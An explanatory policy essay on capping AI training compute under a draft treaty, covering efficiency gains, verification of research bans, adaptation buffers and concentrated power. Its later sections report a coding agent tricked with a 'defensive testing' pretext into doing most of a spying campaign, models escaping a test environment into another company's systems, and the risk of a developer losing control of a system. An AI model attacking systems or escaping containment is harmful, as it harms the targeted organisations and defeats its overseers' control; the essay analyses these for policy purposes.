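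The cap would probably weaken fastest at the beginning. MIRI's figures describe how few resources developers need to match a level of capability that somebody has already reached, which they can do partly by distilling stronger models. The draft treaty would let people keep using today's models, so developers could distill those. Once they had regained today's level, they would have no stronger model to distill, and further progress would depend on new ideas.

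Ho and colleagues also estimate how fast AI would improve if developers kept using the same amount of computing for each training run. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, a little over half that pace. The estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so freezing computing per run might stop most progress or hardly any.

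### Who benefits from cheaper training

Cheaper training helps small and large developers in different ways, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the "access effect" and the "performance effect". The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so developers who were already ahead can build more capable models.

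Both effects come from better chips, which provide more operations per dollar, and better methods, which get more from each operation. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021, so the price fell by roughly three quarters each year.

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to produce today, and better chips and methods together make training eight times cheaper each year. After three years, it would cost about $2 million, which thousands of companies could pay. But a developer that still spends $1 billion would by then get what would have cost about $500 billion at the start. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually be the first to encounter new dangers, even as older capabilities spread to everyone else. A government that watches a few large developers can therefore address the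 most severe risks, at least for a time.

The leaders' advantage shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have brought almost no improvement since. MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy, expects something similar for AI in general. It argues that each additional dollar of computing brings less improvement, so "meek" models with modest budgets will approach the performance of the best ones. This may be true of many everyday uses, but in direct competition, such as financial trading or war, a small advantage can still decide who wins.

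A cap on training would weaken the leaders' advantage in another way, because the richest developer could no longer train a larger model than others who could afford a run at the cap. A great many companies could afford one of 10^24 operations. The developer with the best methods might then be the first to meet a new danger, and regulators might not be watching it. That developer would still probably be one of today's leaders, because they employ many of the best researchers and increasingly keep their methods secret.

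### Would methods keep improving under a cap?

All the estimates of k come from years when developers could run ever larger experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much research a cap would have prevented. It lists 36 improvements used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the computing used in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible under a cap as low as the computing used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or under a cap of eight H100s. The transformer design took about 4 × 10^19 operations to develop, which is 25,000 times below the draft treaty's limit.

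These totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so each discovery took more computing than they show. But the researchers had plenty of computing and little reason to save it. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the improvement of methods.

However, research is using more computing. The median number of operations behind an improvement has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, it would reach 10^24 in 2028, and the draft treaty's limit would then rule out about half of the experiments that use a lot of computing.

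A more serious obstacle for developers under a cap is that some improvements help only in large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from improvements that help at any scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the transformer makes large training runs 10 to 50 times as efficient, while one later refinement to it doesn't make training more efficient. *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment in which the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from sixfold to 26-fold as the training runs became 30 times larger.

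Much of the measured rise in efficiency may therefore have come from using a few good ideas in ever bigger runs. A cap would stop runs from growing. The experiment's results imply an improvement of only about 2.2-fold a year when extrapolated to large runs, though its largest run was about 100,000 times smaller than those. If k fell to 2 under a cap, a tenfold gain would take 3.3 years.

Better data could keep k higher than that. Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent gains come from data, including text that other models write or filter. A cap that counted only the final training run would miss the computing used to prepare this data, so a developer could move much of its spending there. A treaty would need to count the computing used for both data preparation and the final run.

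### Lowering the cap

Governments could also lower the limit as methods improve. Finke discusses how an agreement might raise its limit in steps once AI becomes safer, but accepts that a fixed limit wouldn't pause development in the meantime. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to divide the limit by k every year. The table shows how far a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall.

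| Yearly gain (k) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^21 |
| 6 | 2 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^21 | 1 × 10^20 |
| 16 | 6 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^20 | 1 × 10^18 |

The draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. At a fifth of their rated speed, these chips could do 5 × 10^21 operations in less than three weeks. If methods improved sixfold a year, hidden clusters of the permitted size could easily break the limit after three years, and the parties would have to monitor smaller groups of chips.

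By the fifth year the limit would also affect ordinary science. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, took about 10^20 operations. A treaty could exempt specialised scientific models, but inspectors would have to check each run's purpose as well as its size.

The parties would also have to choose how fast to lower the limit without knowing k. Suppose they lowered it sixfold each year. If k were 16, a permitted run after three years could do what would have taken 19 times the original limit at the start. If k were 3, the limit after three years would be eight times stricter than necessary, needlessly restricting people with harmless uses for the computing. Regular tests of what permitted models can do would help the parties correct the rate, but only after a model had improved.

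### Restricting research

The alternative is to slow the improvement of methods. The draft treaty would ban some AI research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers 28 ways to check that countries obey such a ban. Scher helped draft the treaty, but the paper leaves open which research to ban.

Scher expects a ban to discourage most people even if enforcement is imperfect, because companies and investors usually avoid illegal work. Scher guesses informally that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If methods then improved at a tenth of their old pace, a tenfold gain that used to take 1.3 years would take 13. The gain would probably come sooner than that, because the remaining researchers might concentrate on the most promising ideas and AI systems could do some of the work that people had stopped doing.

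Established companies would be the easiest to check. Inspectors could work inside them full time, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978, and software could search their code for banned experiments. Secret projects would be much harder to find. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most useful against them, and suggests large rewards and asylum for informants. Inspectors might also have the right to search a suspicious site at short notice. The treaty banning chemical weapons already allows such inspections, but no country has ever requested one.

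Another proposal would make secret discoveries less valuable by having inspectors review the code for every big training run and reject unfamiliar methods. A group might find a better method on eight hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and it couldn't use the method on any monitored cluster. This would not stop a state that had hidden a large cluster of its own.

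Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and no known technique could reliably find every group of eight H100s in the world. The problem gets worse once AI systems can do the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, rather than rare experts who might talk. Research restrictions would therefore be far more effective if they began before AI could do most AI research. There may not be much time left to do this. Amodei argues for pacing partly on the grounds that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

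The restrictions would also hinder science. Researchers might have to register their plans and submit results for review before publishing them, in a field where many people share their code openly. Reviewers would have to guess what a result might lead to, which is difficult even for experts. One possible rule would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data, to keep the model from becoming good at AI research. That would also make it less useful to other programmers. Scher warns that governments could use some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government that can read researchers' code, interview them about their work and search their computers could easily use the same powers against critics.

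### Preparing for the spread

Some researchers would rather prepare for the spread of AI than try to prevent it. Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this time to build defences, because the falling cost of training makes it hard to keep a capability from spreading. Pilz and colleagues similarly write that society's ability to limit the harm depends on how long a dangerous capability takes to spread from the leading developer that discovers it to malicious or careless people.

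The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think attempts to stop AI capabilities from spreading are hard to enforce and leave society exposed when they fail, because people who relied on keeping a capability secret may have no other protection. They would put most defences outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, but an email filter or browser can still block the fraud.

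The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber security. There was even less time to warn the public about the Chinese model Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI published their test of it on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to release its weights by 27 July. In the test, the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks.

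There is no buffer against attackers who can use the leader's own model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 spying campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The group told the agent that it was doing defensive testing, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the detailed work, though only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Developers may also fail to notice what a model can do until it is on sale, which leaves less time to prepare.

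Four to seven months is enough to fix many known flaws, but not to replace the old software in hospitals or power stations. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful intrusions exploit basic failings, such as missed software updates or unchanged passwords. Defenders can fix many of these quickly. They can also use the leaders' newest models to search for flaws before attackers have models as good. But Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI is now finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them, in which case better detection alone won't be enough.

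The case for preparation is weaker for biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse model. They recommend defences for most capabilities, but want governments to be ready to restrict the few that strongly favour the attacker. This seems better than applying either policy to every capability. A limit on training can also support preparation by giving defenders time to deal with existing models before they face stronger ones.

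### When one builder is enough

Preparation is a good response to misuse because attackers often use weaker models than defenders do. But a system that its own developer couldn't control would probably appear first at a leading developer, so no defender would have a better model to use against it. The buffer wouldn't help, because it begins when the capability first appears, and by then the harm might already be under way.

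Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape control so easily, and expect people to manage it with ordinary engineering safeguards, such as monitoring AI systems and restricting their access. Woodward and Rogoyski take a similar view of OpenAI's accident in July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They blame the people who had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. Better isolation might well have prevented the accident, but the accident also shows that a leading developer can get basic containment wrong. Isolation would have to work much better against a system more capable than its guards.

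The number of builders still matters. Suppose each developer of such a system independently had a 2% chance of losing control of it. The chance of at least one failure would be about 4% with two developers and 33% with 20. Keeping the technology to a few developers would therefore reduce the danger but not remove it. If each developer's chance of failure were 20%, the risk with only two would be 36%. If one builder is enough to cause a catastrophe, removing the danger would require the leaders to stop as well as the followers.

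### The danger of concentrated power

If followers stop and leaders don't, a few companies and governments could gain enormous power over everyone else. Other countries have already experienced this dependence. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the company switched them off, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, had no contractual remedy. A government with the only superintelligence could do far worse than cut off a service, and its own citizens would be at risk too.

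Letting AI spread would only partly solve this. Open-weight models give people an alternative if a supplier cuts them off, and they make it harder for one company to set prices or censor what everyone reads. But because of the performance effect, the leaders can keep a better model for themselves while older ones spread. If a lead of a few months is enough to seize power, free access to an older model may not protect anyone.

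A cap that also binds the leaders has the advantage of keeping them from moving further ahead. But they would still have the best existing models, and the officials who inspected chips and approved research would have a great deal of power. The longer the limit lasted, the more power these officials would need, because improving methods would require them to monitor smaller clusters and more researchers.

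An agreement could reduce these dangers by giving other countries a say in the inspections and a guaranteed right to use existing models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a frontier developer negotiate such guarantees, pool resources with their neighbours, and make sure they can run open-weight models on their own computers. The guarantees would matter most under a long limit, because countries that had given up building frontier models would have no other way to get better ones.
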